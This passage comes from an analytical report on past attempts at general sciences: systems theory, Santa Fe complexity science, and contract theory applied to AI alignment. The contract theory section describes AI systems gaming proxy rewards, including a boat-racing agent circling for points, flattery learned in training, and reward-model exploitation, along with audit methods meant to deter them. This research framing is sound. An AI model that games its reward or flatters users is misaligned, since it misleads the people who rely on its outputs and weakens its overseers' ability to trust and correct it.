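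In December 2024 Shalizi added that this account had run together at least four strands of work:

- control engineering, signal processing and the theory of automata
- the building of large information systems for bodies such as NASA and the Pentagon
- attempts by people with that training to solve social problems
- the woolly philosophising that had prompted the original complaint

Hoos's argument is mainly about the attempts to solve social problems, and it does little to discredit control engineering. Defenders, in turn, can't use the success of control engineering to show that the philosophy is right.

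Shalizi has also become less sure about Berlinski. Shalizi still thinks some of the criticisms are fully deserved, but that others are unfair or misunderstand their targets. Shalizi names no passages but remembers the worst ones as digressions from the main argument, and would now reread the book before giving it to a student. These doubts come partly from Berlinski's later advocacy of intelligent design, which Shalizi takes as a sign of poor scientific judgement.

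### The defenders' account

Gaines (1978), defending the field in *Progress in General Systems Research*, told fellow researchers that they were united by a "systems approach", meaning the freedom to use ideas from one field in another, rather than by a general theory. He admitted that the literature fully illustrated the dangers of superficiality, obfuscation and overstretched analogies. He thought that suitable mathematics had finally become available but that the field had far to go in using it. He counted it as progress that systems researchers could speak confidently of a common field without agreeing on what a system is. A funder might see that as a warning, because people who can't agree on what they are studying will struggle to agree on when a law about it has failed.

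In Huchingson's summary, Laszlo blamed institutions, arguing that specialists feared innovation and that universities tied money and prestige to single disciplines. His argument has some merit. Thirty years after the society's founding, Huchingson found only a handful of degree programmes in systems studies in North America, and students had to master a traditional discipline as well as the systems literature.

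But universities did make room for other hybrid fields. By 1956, as Boulding noted, biochemistry, biophysics and astrophysics were well established. Huchingson adds that biology, where systems ideas should have had the most influence, was still making important discoveries by taking organisms apart. Institutional resistance probably slowed systems theory, but a few striking results would have made that resistance much easier to overcome.

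### What survived, and what it predicts

The parts that lasted mostly belong to particular disciplines. Bertalanffy's theory of open systems, which exchange matter with their surroundings, was used in physiology and the study of drugs. His best-known equation describes animal growth. An animal absorbs material through surfaces, which increase with the square of its length, and uses it up throughout its body, whose volume increases with the cube. Its growth rate in length is therefore proportional to the length it has left to grow. If a fish with a maximum length of 100 cm grows at 16 cm a year when it is 20 cm long, it will grow at 4 cm a year when it is 80 cm long.

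Fisheries scientists still use Bertalanffy's growth model. It is a result in biology, because it depends on facts about the surfaces and volumes of organisms that have no obvious counterpart in a firm. Bertalanffy also published it in the 1930s, so it can't count as a return on the later funding for general systems theory.

Judging by this record, a new programme that starts from a word as broad as "system" can expect to produce a society, a journal and a classification, even with secure funding, and any lasting results will probably belong to one discipline. "Alignment" could become as broad if it comes to cover every case in which a part fails to serve a whole.

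The record is much weaker evidence about a narrower hypothesis with a stated mechanism, such as the claim that selection on an imperfect measure tends to make the measure worse. Researchers can also test such a claim in ways that Miller's group could not, for example by training the same language model many times under different amounts of pressure on a proxy and measuring how performance on the real goal changes. Nobody can rerun a school system like that, so evidence about institutions will still arrive slowly. A funder could therefore ask applicants to derive a prediction about schools from the model experiments and publish it before looking at the school data. Miller's journal asked for hypotheses of roughly this kind in principle, and a new programme could make one a condition of its second grant.

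## The Santa Fe Institute and complexity science

The Santa Fe Institute is a small private research centre in New Mexico. Its researchers study complex systems, such as ant colonies, cities and stock markets, which have many interacting parts and behave in ways that are hard to work out from the parts alone. Its founders set out in 1984 to build a general science of such systems. Cybernetics and general systems theory had similar aims but largely failed to last as unified fields, while the institute is still running after more than forty years.

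### Large plans and a small budget

George Cowan, a chemist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, began holding weekly discussions with senior colleagues in 1982. They wanted a university without departments. According to German's *Conception to birth*, the physicist Murray Gell-Mann hoped for an endowment of $300 million. Li Vigni (2025), in *The Santa Fe Institute's Economic and Geographical Influence on the Computational Bent*, cites a 1984 plan for $230 million, enough for forty chairs, a hundred scientists, and laboratories. The Santa Fe Institute's budget for 1985 was $83,000.

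The institute got federal money partly through personal contacts. Cowan knew the head of research at the Department of Energy, who arranged $250,000 a year for four years. The head of the National Science Foundation matched that after a dinner at which a former governor of New Mexico challenged him on how the foundation could support anything new if experts only reviewed proposals in their own fields.

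Li Vigni reports that the institute's budget settled at around $12 million a year in the early 2000s. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Santa Fe Institute* show spending of $17.0 million in 2024. American consumer prices rose by about 70% over that period, so the institute has probably not grown in real terms. Its income is uneven, at $9.2 million in 2023 and $51.8 million in 2024. It received three-quarters of its contributions from 2019 to 2024 in two of those six years.

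The institute has a small resident faculty without tenure and roughly 100 external professors, who keep their university jobs and visit. It has no laboratories. The founders wanted some but couldn't afford them, and when the institute moved to a residential area in the 1990s, the city banned laboratories on the site. Its main equipment is computers, which are cheap. In 2013 it replaced its computing cluster for $50,000.

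### A bank pays for economics

In 1986 John Reed, the chief executive of Citicorp, wanted to know why the bank's economists had not foreseen its losses in Latin America. He paid for a 1987 workshop, co-led by the economist Kenneth Arrow, at which ten economists and ten scientists from the institute talked for two weeks. Reed then committed $1 million over four years to an economics programme under W. Brian Arthur.

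The best-known product of that programme is an artificial stock market, which Arthur, John Holland and colleagues described in 1997. Standard models assumed that traders are rational and have the same expectations. In the artificial market, each trader has many rules for forecasting prices, relies on those that have worked best and replaces the worst. The price stays close to the value that standard theory gives if traders revise their rules slowly, but bubbles and crashes appear if they revise them more often.

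The method for replacing rules came from Holland's genetic algorithm, which imitates biological mutation and selection, so it is a good example of a tool moving between fields. The model shows that learning alone can produce bubbles, but not that real bubbles arise this way or that the bank could have used it to foresee its losses.

### Scaling laws in animals

The institute came closest to a general law with its work on scaling. In 1932 the physiologist Max Kleiber found that the energy an animal uses at rest rises roughly as its body mass to the power 3/4:

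B = B₀ × M^(3/4)

B is the metabolic rate, M is the mass and B₀ is a constant. Doubling the mass multiplies the metabolic rate by 2^(3/4), or about 1.68, so an animal twice as heavy uses 16% less energy per kilogram.

In 1997 the physicist Geoffrey West, later the institute's president, and the ecologists James Brown and Brian Enquist proposed a mechanism. They assumed that blood vessels branch until they reach every part of the body, that the smallest vessels are the same size in every species, and that evolution has minimised the energy needed to pump blood. Metabolic rate is then proportional to the number of capillaries.

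Suppose one animal has eight times as many capillaries as another. In the model, it needs eight times the total cross-section of vessels at each level of branching. The distance from heart to capillary grows as the cube root of the number of capillaries, so it doubles. The animal then has 8 × 2 = 16 times as much blood. Since blood is a roughly constant share of body mass, the animal is also 16 times as heavy. Its metabolic rate is eight times as high, and 8 = 16^(3/4), so metabolic rate grows as the 3/4 power of mass.

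An older theory predicts an exponent of 2/3 instead, because animals lose heat through their surface. The two exponents are hard to tell apart when body mass doubles, since energy use rises 1.59 times under 2/3 and 1.68 times under 3/4. But an elephant 100,000 times as heavy as a mouse should use about 2,200 times as much energy under 2/3 and 5,600 times as much under 3/4. Dodds, Rothman and Weitz reanalysed the classic data on mammals and birds in 2001 and found little evidence for rejecting 2/3. In 2010 Kolokotrones and colleagues found that the exponent for mammals rises with body mass, so no single power law fits. This would explain why studies of different-sized animals had disagreed. The 1997 model needs changes to reproduce the rising exponent.

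### Scaling laws in cities

In 2007 Luís Bettencourt, West and colleagues fitted the same kind of equation to cities, with population in place of mass. The table compares some of their exponents with the one for animals.

| Quantity | Exponent | When size doubles | Change per kilogram or per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metabolic rate of animals | 0.75 | × 1.68 | −16% |
| Road surface, German cities | 0.83 | × 1.78 | −11% |
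| Household electricity, German cities | 1.00 | × 2.00 | none |
| Total wages, US cities | 1.12 | × 2.17 | +9% |
| New patents, US cities | 1.27 | × 2.41 | +21% |

Infrastructure tends to grow more slowly than a city's population, while economic output and serious crime tend to grow faster. A typical exponent for output is 1.15, which means output per person rises 11% when a city's population doubles. The 15% that people often quote is the exponent minus one.

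In 2013 Bettencourt published a mechanism for how roads and social encounters scale with a city's population. If the population grows 64-fold, people spread out until the cost of crossing the city balances the benefit of meeting others. In the model, this happens when the land area has grown 16-fold, so population density and the distance across the city have both quadrupled. Neighbours then live half as far apart, so each person needs half as much road, and the road network grows 32-fold. With twice as many people per unit of road, each person has twice as many encounters, and total encounters grow 128-fold. The resulting exponents, 5/6 for roads and 7/6 for anything that depends on encounters, are close to the typical measured values.

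Cosma Shalizi, the critic of cybernetics and systems theory, reanalysed the American data on income and economic output in 2011. Shalizi found that city totals fit a power law well mostly because big cities have more of everything. Size explains little of the variation in output per person, a logarithmic curve fits that variation about as well as a power law, and the remaining effect comes from specialised service industries concentrating in large cities. In 2015 Elsa Arcaute and colleagues redrew the boundaries of cities in England and Wales in many ways. Most quantities grew in proportion to population, and where they did not, the exponent depended heavily on the boundary used.

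The animal and city theories were both developed by fitting a power law and then deriving its exponent from the geometry of a network, but their mechanisms have much less in common. In both, a larger system needs less network for each unit it serves, but blood vessels form a tree supplied by one pump, while roads have many routes and no centre. The extra output of large cities comes from encounters between people, which have no counterpart in the animal model. Applying the animal formula to a flat network would have given an exponent of 2/3 for roads, well below the measured 0.83. Researchers learned from the biological work what to look for in cities, but they needed a new theory to explain what they found.

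### Is complexity a science?

In its first decade, the institute looked for a general theory of complex adaptive systems. Horgan's *From Complexity to Perplexity* (Scientific American, 1995) reported that some of the institute's own researchers doubted there was one. Jack Cowan, a mathematical biologist and one of the founders, complained of "tremendous hype". The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith called artificial life, the study of lifelike computer programs, "basically a fact-free science". Later accounts, including Li Vigni's *Complexity sciences*, apply "fact-free" to the whole institute, though Maynard Smith was describing only artificial life.

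Horgan's article had a large effect on the institute. Li Vigni reports that the institute officially gave up the general theory, removed some people, and turned to narrower theories of subjects such as contagion and ageing, which still crossed fields. A new president, the microbiologist Ellen Goldberg, encouraged work with experimenters elsewhere. The paper on animal scaling, which appeared two years after the article, fits this narrower approach well.

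A different defence is that complexity science never needed shared laws because it is united by its methods. The alignment researcher Nora Ammann made this case to a sceptic, Oliver Habryka, in a written dialogue, *Complex systems research as a field (and its relevance to AI Alignment)* (2023). Most fields are defined by what they study, such as living things or markets. Ammann argued that complexity researchers instead share tools, such as network theory and the mathematics of systems that change over time, and can correct each other's use of them.

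Habryka liked the idea but asked, "Where are the wins?" One candidate was an index that forecasts a country's growth from the complexity of its economy. Habryka expected it to be bogus, looked for a rebuttal, found none and became somewhat less sceptical. In the same dialogue, Ammann conceded that some work called complexity science has little substance and that visible successes are rarer than she would have predicted. She suggested that successful ideas become mainstream and are no longer called complexity science. That may be true, but defenders of cybernetics make the same argument, and it could be used to excuse almost any lack of results.

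Garrett Baker, in *On Complexity Science* (2024), thinks the field shares the question of how particles would interact if they could "think". Li Vigni calls complexity a "platform", where specialists share tools and meeting places while keeping their identities as physicists or biologists. Li Vigni's description seems the best account of how the institute works. If it is right, a funder could get much of the benefit from workshops and training. The institute's summer schools taught more than a thousand students between 1988 and 2010.

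In *The Chaoplexity Delusion*, Horgan still doubts that a unified theory is coming, even with tools like ChatGPT. He argues that more powerful computers give researchers more ways to model the world, which makes them less likely to settle on one true account.

### Collective cooperative intelligence

*Collective cooperative intelligence* (Barfuss, Flack and colleagues, 2025) applies the methods approach to AI. It proposes combining complex systems science with multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several AI agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Jessica Flack works at the Santa Fe Institute, and another author, Joel Leibo, works at Google DeepMind. Complexity researchers usually study simple agents, using equations they can analyse. Reinforcement learning researchers simulate more sophisticated agents, but their simulations take a lot of computing power and are hard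 to interpret.

The proposed bridge replaces the noisy learning process with an equation for its average course. At each step, an agent multiplies its probability of choosing an action by exp(ηδ), where δ measures how much better than expected the action turned out and η is the learning rate. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If an agent is equally likely to cooperate or defect, and ηδ is 0.1 for cooperating and −0.1 for defecting, its probability of cooperating rises from 50% to 55%.

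Barfuss and colleagues apply this to two agents who share a resource. Each does better in the short run by exploiting the other, but each defector adds 10 percentage points to the chance that the resource collapses in that step. After a collapse, both agents suffer a loss at every step, and the chance of recovery is 1% per step.

The outcome depends on the discount factor, which is how much a reward one step away counts compared with the same reward now. Both agents always learn to defect when it is below 0.7 and to cooperate when it is above 0.85. If both defect, the collapse comes after five steps on average, and a loss five steps away counts for 17% of its full value at a discount factor of 0.7 but 44% at 0.85. Between 0.7 and 0.85, the agents' starting behaviour decides the outcome. When the discount factor rises slowly, they switch to cooperation at about 0.83, but when it falls again,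 they keep cooperating until 0.7.

These are precise results about a very small model. Barfuss and colleagues think it highly likely that large simulations have similar tipping points, but they leave large groups of varied agents as an open problem. A good test of whether the results carry over would be to use the small model to predict where a large simulation will tip, before running the simulation.

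Even a successful test would be only partly relevant to alignment, because agents can cooperate with each other in ways that harm the people they should serve. For example, two pricing programs can learn to cooperate by keeping prices high, so their customers pay more.

### Why the institute may have lasted

Low fixed costs probably helped the institute survive. Universities pay most of the external professors, and there are no laboratories to maintain, so the institute could get through a year like 2023, when it spent $7.4 million more than it took in. It has also had several kinds of sponsor, whereas the Illinois cybernetics laboratory depended mainly on the armed forces. But Li Vigni argues in *Hayek at the Santa Fe Institute* that the institute's approach to fundraising tends to turn science into a commodity.

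Prestige mattered too, since the founders could telephone almost anyone in American science, and popular books spread the institute's name. Visitors could take part without giving up their careers, although Li Vigni warns that young researchers who spend time at a complexity institute may struggle to find permanent jobs afterwards. The institute also survived because it was willing to change its aim, but a funder who had paid for a general theory would not have got one.

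One surviving institute is weak evidence for any of these explanations, because every feature of a survivor can look like a cause of its survival. The Macy conferences were also cheap and relied on visitors, but they ended after seven years. Li Vigni counts more than sixty complexity institutes worldwide. Many follow the same low-cost model, and some no longer seem to be active. Comparing those that closed with those that lasted would be much more informative. Luck also played a part at Santa Fe, where Citicorp's money followed from a chance meeting between Reed and one of the institute's supporters.

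## Contract theory applied to AI systems

Contract theory studies how one party can get another to act in its interest when it cannot observe everything that matters or write it into a contract. Economists developed the theory to explain wages, insurance and who owns firms, and Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström shared the 2016 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences for this work. Contract theorists built exact models of a fairly narrow problem, unlike systems theorists, who wanted laws for everything from cells to states. AI researchers have borrowed contract theory's models since at least 2018, and their work is the best-documented attempt to apply results about institutions to AI.

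### Why contracts fail

If a ministry could observe everything a teacher does and knows, it could write a contract that pays only for good teaching. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) takes from the economists Laffont and Martimort the point that a contract can fully control an agent whose aims conflict with the principal's if the agent has no private information. Most of contract theory is therefore about what the principal cannot see or prove.

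Moral hazard is hidden action, as when an education ministry can't see whether a teacher prepares new lessons or repeats last year's. Adverse selection is hidden information about the agent, such as whether an applicant is patient with slow learners. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) separates them by timing, since adverse selection concerns what the agent knows before the two parties start dealing with each other and moral hazard what the agent does afterwards. Employers usually reduce moral hazard by tying pay to results, and adverse selection by requiring qualifications that unsuitable applicants would find hard to get.

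Something is non-verifiable if it can't be proved to a court. A head teacher and a teacher may both know that the teacher's lessons are dull, but if neither can prove it, no enforceable contract can make the teacher's pay depend on it.

An incomplete contract leaves out some situations that may arise. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The promise looks complete, but it doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten.

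### A bonus that destroys value

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) argue in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that many employees get a fixed wage, even when the employer can measure some of their output, because most jobs include several tasks and a bonus for one draws effort away from the others.

In an example with made-up numbers, a worker has two tasks, and the employer can measure only one. The worker gives 10 units of effort at no personal cost, and effort beyond that costs the worker half the square of the extra units. The value to the employer is the square root of the product of measured and unmeasured effort.

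With no bonus, the worker doesn't mind how the 10 units are divided and follows the employer's wishes. The best split is 5 and 5, which is worth √(5 × 5) = 5.

Now the employer pays a bonus of 2 per unit of measured effort. Each unit the worker moves from the unmeasured task to the measured one earns 2 and takes no extra effort, so the worker moves them all. The worker also adds 2 units of effort, the point at which one more unit would cost as much as it earns. The split is now 12 and 0, so the employer pays 24 in bonuses for output worth √(12 × 0) = 0.

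Even a bonus of 0.01 would ruin the output, because it would still pay the worker to abandon the unmeasured task. The best bonus is therefore zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a whole class of such cases, under these assumptions:

- The cost of effort depends only on the total, so effort on one task can replace effort on the other unit for unit.
- The employer can't measure the second task at all, and the output is worthless without it.
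- The worker will do some work for a fixed wage and will divide it as the employer asks.
- Pay is a fixed sum plus a constant amount per unit of measured output.

The first assumption matters a great deal. Suppose the worker instead has 5 free units for each task and can't move them. A bonus of 0.5 then raises measured effort to 5.5 and leaves unmeasured effort at 5. Value rises to about 5.24, while the extra effort costs the worker only 0.125, so both sides can agree on a wage that leaves them better off. The case for a bonus is stronger if work on one task makes the other easier. Whether test-based pay harms a school therefore depends partly on whether test practice crowds out other teaching or supports it, which can't be determined from the theory.

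The model fits some facts about firms. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies finding that electronics companies tended to employ their own sales staff, rather than use independent agents, where individual sales were hard to measure. At fast-food chains, franchisees kept at least 90% of any extra sales, while managers of company-owned stores typically got no performance pay. Franchisees also own the long-term value of the store, so they have a reason not to neglect it for quick sales. Economists knew these facts before the model existed, so the facts support it less strongly than a successful prediction would.

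### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, treat an AI system's reward function as a contract. A reward function assigns a score to each action in each situation. They describe a case in which OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system collected points by going in circles without finishing the race.

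Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, because designers leave things out of reward functions for much the same reasons that people leave things out of contracts. Designers don't foresee every situation, and covering more of them takes time. Some goals can't yet be expressed in a form that a learning algorithm can use. Designers may also plan to revise the reward later, as firms plan to renegotiate contracts.

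Under the multitask model, a designer may do better to weaken or even drop a self-driving car's reward for speed, because speed is easier to reward than letting other drivers merge. In the theory of ownership, an employer can sometimes solve moral hazard by selling the business to the agent, who then keeps all the profit. For a system that tags photos on a social network, the counterpart would be a reward that also depends on advertising revenue, staff recruitment and bad publicity. But these quantities are also proxies, and they mostly measure what is good for the company.

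Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main proposal, which comes from law, is to build AI that can predict what a community would condemn. A worker paid per box carried across a room will walk around a vase in the way, although the contract doesn't mention vases. Courts, customs and the worker's own conscience add implied terms to the contract. A robot rewarded only for boxes will knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield don't think designers can supply a list of norms, because the right action depends on the circumstances. For example, nobody may care about the vase if the boxes hold urgently needed medical equipment.

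Language models have since learned a great deal about such norms, but mostly as a by-product of training on human writing. That training would have happened without the analogy to contracts. A model that can predict disapproval of an action won't necessarily avoid it, so part of the proposal remains unresolved.

### When a proxy leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens when a system keeps optimising a proxy that omits some of what people value. Its example is a content recommendation site with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four. Because attention and screen space are limited, the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100.

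The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose the site starts with low revenue but high diversity and well-being, and the system treats the two rewarded attributes equally:

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

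At first the proxy and true value rise together. But the system keeps optimizing the proxy after true value peaks, because the proxy can still rise, and true value then falls.

The general theorem gives a worse result. Under two conditions, true value eventually falls below any given level. The first is that people can't keep trading one attribute for another without loss. Formally, for every level of value, the set of possible states at least that good must be compact, which here means that no attribute can go to infinity in either direction within the set. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the table, diversity and well-being can't fall below zero, which limits the damage.

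For example, the first condition fails if there are two attributes, true value is their sum, and the sum can't exceed 10. A system could then push one attribute to 1,000 and the other to −990, and true value would still be 10.

The theorem also assumes that the proxy stays fixed and that the system optimizes it as far as possible. It doesn't predict how soon the harm begins, so a developer who stops training early may avoid the harm.

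Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. The system can leave the omitted attributes as they are, which is hard to arrange when nobody has listed them. Or people can keep changing the proxy so that it covers what currently matters most to them. This works if the system moves slowly and wastes nothing, and if people can see the current state of the world and judge it correctly. A ministry that regularly changes what its tests cover is trying something similar.

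Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the human a principal and the system an agent, and they cite the work on incomplete contracts, but their proof uses no result from contract theory. The model has no wages or hidden effort, and the theorem would still hold without the economic terms.

### What changes when the agent is a model

Contract theorists built their models for people. Several of the features they assumed are missing in an AI model, or take a different form:

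| | Employee | AI model in training | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interests | Exist before the job | Training produces the model's dispositions | The developer can try to change them |
| Leaving | Can quit | Cannot refuse the terms | The terms need not beat another offer |
| Reward | Money the worker values | A number the training algorithm uses to adjust the model | The reward changes the agent itself |
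| Copying | Impossible | Cheap | The developer can repeat a test exactly, but all copies share the same flaws |
| Inspection | The employer can't see thoughts | The developer can record every internal calculation but can interpret few of them | Less is hidden, but much remains unclear |

A large part of contract theory doesn't apply to AI models, because a model can't quit and has no income to protect. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis, a bonus tied to a noisy measure makes a worker's income uncertain, and the employer has to pay extra to make up for it. Much of the earlier theory is about balancing that cost against the benefit of stronger incentives, but an AI developer doesn't have that cost.

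The multitask result applies better to AI systems because it assumes only that the agent has limited effort and puts more of it into rewarded tasks, not that the agent dislikes work. A model that can write only so many words, or run only so many steps, has to divide them among its tasks.

The most important difference between paying an employee and training a model is probably that training changes what the model tends to do. An employee may stop chasing a bonus when the bonus ends, but a model that learned to flatter during training may go on flattering after the rewards stop.

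*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) notes that economists usually take an agent's goals as given, while AI developers have to create them. But it argues that the two problems are equivalent at a deeper level, because in both a principal with limited power over how an agent works is trying to get certain actions out of it. Parents, managers and military leaders also try to instil goals, and programmers often have to work around software they can't change. The contrast between employees and models is therefore a matter of degree, though it still matters in practice because developers can retrain many copies of a model to find out which method works best, and employers can't do this with workers.

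### LaCroix's three axes

LaCroix distinguishes three separate axes of misalignment: objectives (bad proxies), information (hidden behaviour) and principals (disagreement among them). Predictive policing has a problem on each. The software uses past arrests as a proxy for crime, but arrests largely reflect where the police have been. Residents can't inspect or correct the software. Developers, police and residents want different things from it. A developer could fix any one of these problems without fixing the other two.

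The information axis covers moral hazard, adverse selection and non-verifiability. LaCroix assigns a model's unobservable internal operations to moral hazard and its uninterpretable inner workings to adverse selection. These are nearly the same thing, so the terms no longer mark the difference in timing that helps an economist choose a remedy. They would be more useful if adverse selection described a developer deciding whether to release a model with unknown tendencies, and moral hazard described what the model does unobserved after release.

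LaCroix also holds that information gaps can cause a principal-agent problem even if both sides want the same thing. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, however, a fixed wage leads to the best possible outcome when principal and agent share an objective, even though the principal can't see the agent's effort. LaCroix seems to have in mind an agent who acts against the principal's wishes by mistake. Better communication might prevent such mistakes, but better incentives would not.

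LaCroix's claim that artificial agents, unlike people, have no inherent values needs qualifying. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw a similar contrast but add that once training has begun with a faulty reward, the system's goal and the designer's can conflict much as two people's goals can.

A stronger objection is that a model already has tendencies when a developer starts training it on ratings. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) built reward models, which score answers in place of human raters, from three families of language models and trained them all on the same set of preferences. Each still favoured answers from its own family, by about 0.1 standard deviations on average. Nobody designed this bias, which came at least partly from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

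People didn't choose the tendencies that resulted from pretraining, although LaCroix could reply that they chose the pretraining text too. A developer who wants different behaviour has to work against those tendencies. In that respect, the developer is more like an employer with a new recruit than LaCroix allows.

LaCroix predicts that alignment gets harder as systems become more general, spread to more uses and affect more varied groups of people. LaCroix's example of an easier case is AlphaFold, which has the narrow, well-defined task of predicting the shapes of proteins. The prediction is plausible but difficult to test, because LaCroix also argues that nobody can measure misalignment, even in principle, when the objective is complex enough. If so, nobody could measure it in the systems where alignment should be hardest.

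### Has it changed how anyone trains a model?

For several years, researchers who borrowed from contract theory mostly gave new names to known problems. LaCroix proposes no new technical methods and recommends institutions such as audits, incident reports and public consultation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's two remedies, limiting a system's impact and revising its goal through interaction, were already under study in AI research, and the theorem gave a reason for them. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns a person's goal by observing that person, owes more to game theory in general than to the theory of contracts between parties whose interests conflict. LaCroix describes economics as its basis, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call the method cooperative because robot and human share a goal in principle.

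AI developers also weaken incentives. When they train a model on ratings, they usually penalize it for moving too far from the original model, which limits how strongly training pushes the model toward high ratings. This resembles contract theory's advice to keep bonuses small, but machine learning researchers seem to have adopted the penalty for their own reasons.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI systems and credit its core result to Holmstrom and Milgrom. Wang and Huang add an index meant to predict which qualities a model will neglect. A developer can calculate how a reward model responds to each quality of an answer, whereas an employer can't look up how a worker responds to each part of a pay scheme.

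For a quality that the reward model measures, the index is

D = λ × (r / w) + (1 − λ)

Here r is the weight the reward model gives to the quality, w is the weight the developer would give it, and λ is how far the score, rather than the developer's real goal, drives the model's behaviour. For a quality the reward model misses, D is 1 − λ.

Suppose accuracy, pleasantness and originality matter equally, with w = 1 for each, and λ is 0.5. If the reward model gives accuracy a weight of 0.6 and pleasantness 1.4 and ignores originality, the indices are 0.8 for accuracy, 1.2 for pleasantness and 0.5 for originality. The model is then likely to put too much effort into pleasantness and too little into accuracy and especially originality.

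Wang and Huang are wrong to treat an index below 1 as a sign of too little effort. Suppose the reward model measures only accuracy, again with a weight of 0.6. The indices are then 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5. If effort is equally productive everywhere, each quality should ideally get a third of it. The total is fixed and accuracy has the highest index, so accuracy gets more than a third even though its index is below 1. The index can still rank the three qualities. But Wang and Huang haven't tested it on a real model, and calculating it requires the developer's true weights, which are often the hardest part of alignment to find out.

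Wang and colleagues did run experiments. They treated a language model as a firm and its reward model as a regulator, and they fixed their hypotheses before each experiment. In one, they audited a random share of the model's answers during training. An audit replaced the cheap reward model's score with that of a larger, more trusted one, and imposed a fine if the cheap score had been much too generous. They varied the chance of an audit and the size of the fine but kept the product of the two constant. AI judges then compared the trained model's answers with those it gave before this training:

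| Chance of an audit | Rate of the fine | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | – | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

In Gary Becker's economic theory of crime, as applied here, a constant expected fine should deter equally well however it is divided between the chance of an audit and the size of the fine. The results contradicted that prediction and supported the rival view that certain punishment deters better than severe punishment. The fines probably produced most of the gain from frequent audits, since 5% audits reached about 71% with fines and only 68.0% without them. This comparison matters because frequent audits also feed more of the trusted score into training, which could have explained the gain by itself.

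Two common fixes, penalising long answers (60.4%) and using the lower of two reward models' scores (61.4%), did worse than no audits. The results did not support a third idea from economics, that firms gain more from regulators recruited from their own industry. Reward models favoured their own model family but weren't easier to exploit.

This is a real transfer of ideas from economics, but on a small scale. The models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, the audits covered one pairing of model and reward model, and another reward model's score stood in for the truth. A machine learning researcher might have tried random checks without reading Becker. Economics added the comparison at a constant expected fine, which isn't an obvious experiment to run otherwise. It is too early to know whether any large developer will adopt the method.

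### What economists have got back

So far, economists seem to have got very little in return. Wang and Huang suggest that economists could use AI agents as experimental subjects, since a researcher can set an agent's incentives exactly and repeat the experiment at will. This would be useful for the multitask model, because employers rarely let anyone randomise a whole pay scheme. But it is still a suggestion, and Wang and colleagues say their results support no causal claims about real economies or regulators.

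Their audit experiment shows why that caution is sensible. They attribute part of the advantage of frequent audits to how training works, because a rare but enormous fine lets a few answers dominate an update to the model. Nothing similar happens when a tax office fines a firm. A result about deterrence in models could therefore match one about people but have a different cause, so an economist would have to test it again on people before relying on it.

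Applying contract theory to AI has so far needed no new general science. Economists had developed the theory for their own purposes, and small teams applied it to AI. A grant to develop the theory further would probably add little to what economics departments already do. Neither field yet seems to be testing Wang and Huang's index on large models, or the audit results on real pay data, so a grant for either test would fund new work.

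## The Prague group, Softmax and the search for one theory of agents at every scale

A firm consists of people who want different things, and a single person can have conflicting wants, but contract theorists usually treat each party to a deal as one agent with one set of interests. Since 2022 a few researchers have been looking for a theory that would describe people, firms and AI systems in the same terms, as agents made of smaller agents. Such a theory could give a general science of alignment the mathematical core that systems theory never had.

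The main academic attempt at a single theory of agents at every scale is the Alignment of Complex Systems group at Charles University in Prague. Jan Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak launched it in 2022, with Gavin Leech as an early collaborator. Gavenčiak and Leech later worked on Arb Research's review of the field, so its low staffing estimate for *Aligning what?* comes partly from people with firsthand knowledge of that agenda.

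The group's founding idea is the alignment interface, the boundary between two systems with different goals. Such interfaces exist between voters and their government, between the government and an AI company, and between the company and its AI model. Most researchers work on one interface and set the others aside. For example, someone who works on aligning the first very powerful AI with its creators may assume that the AI will then help solve political problems.

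The founders thought there was a significant chance that problems at different interfaces interact strongly. One of their examples is an AI that is good at modelling and persuading people. If its developer gets it to follow instructions perfectly, that solves the problem between company and model. But the company can then use it to sway voters and legislators, which makes the problem between voters and government worse. A government under the company's influence is also less likely to check whether the company's next model is safe.

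### A game theory for wholes and their parts

Game theorists can define exactly what it means for agents on the same level, such as two firms or two countries, to threaten, cooperate with or betray each other. The Prague group calls this "horizontal" game theory and wants a "vertical" counterpart for the relations between a composite agent, meaning one made of other agents, and its parts. For example, a company may want its staff to be more loyal to it while one of its departments competes for the same loyalty.

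Whether a company is an agent is partly a matter of convenience. Kulveit, borrowing a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, counts a system as an agent when describing it in terms of goals and beliefs is a short and efficient way to predict what it will do. For example, "the cat is chasing the mouse" predicts the cat's behavior far more briefly than a description of its muscles and nerves would. Even a university tea society counts as an agent by this test, though a weak one.

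In *Hierarchical Agency* (late 2024), a conversation with the AI model Claude, Kulveit sets out what a good theory would need. The whole and its parts must be mathematical objects of the same type, so that a company can itself be part of something larger. These objects must represent goals and beliefs, including goals about other levels. The theory must also be rich enough to describe real situations, such as a whole that gains agency at the expense of its parts.

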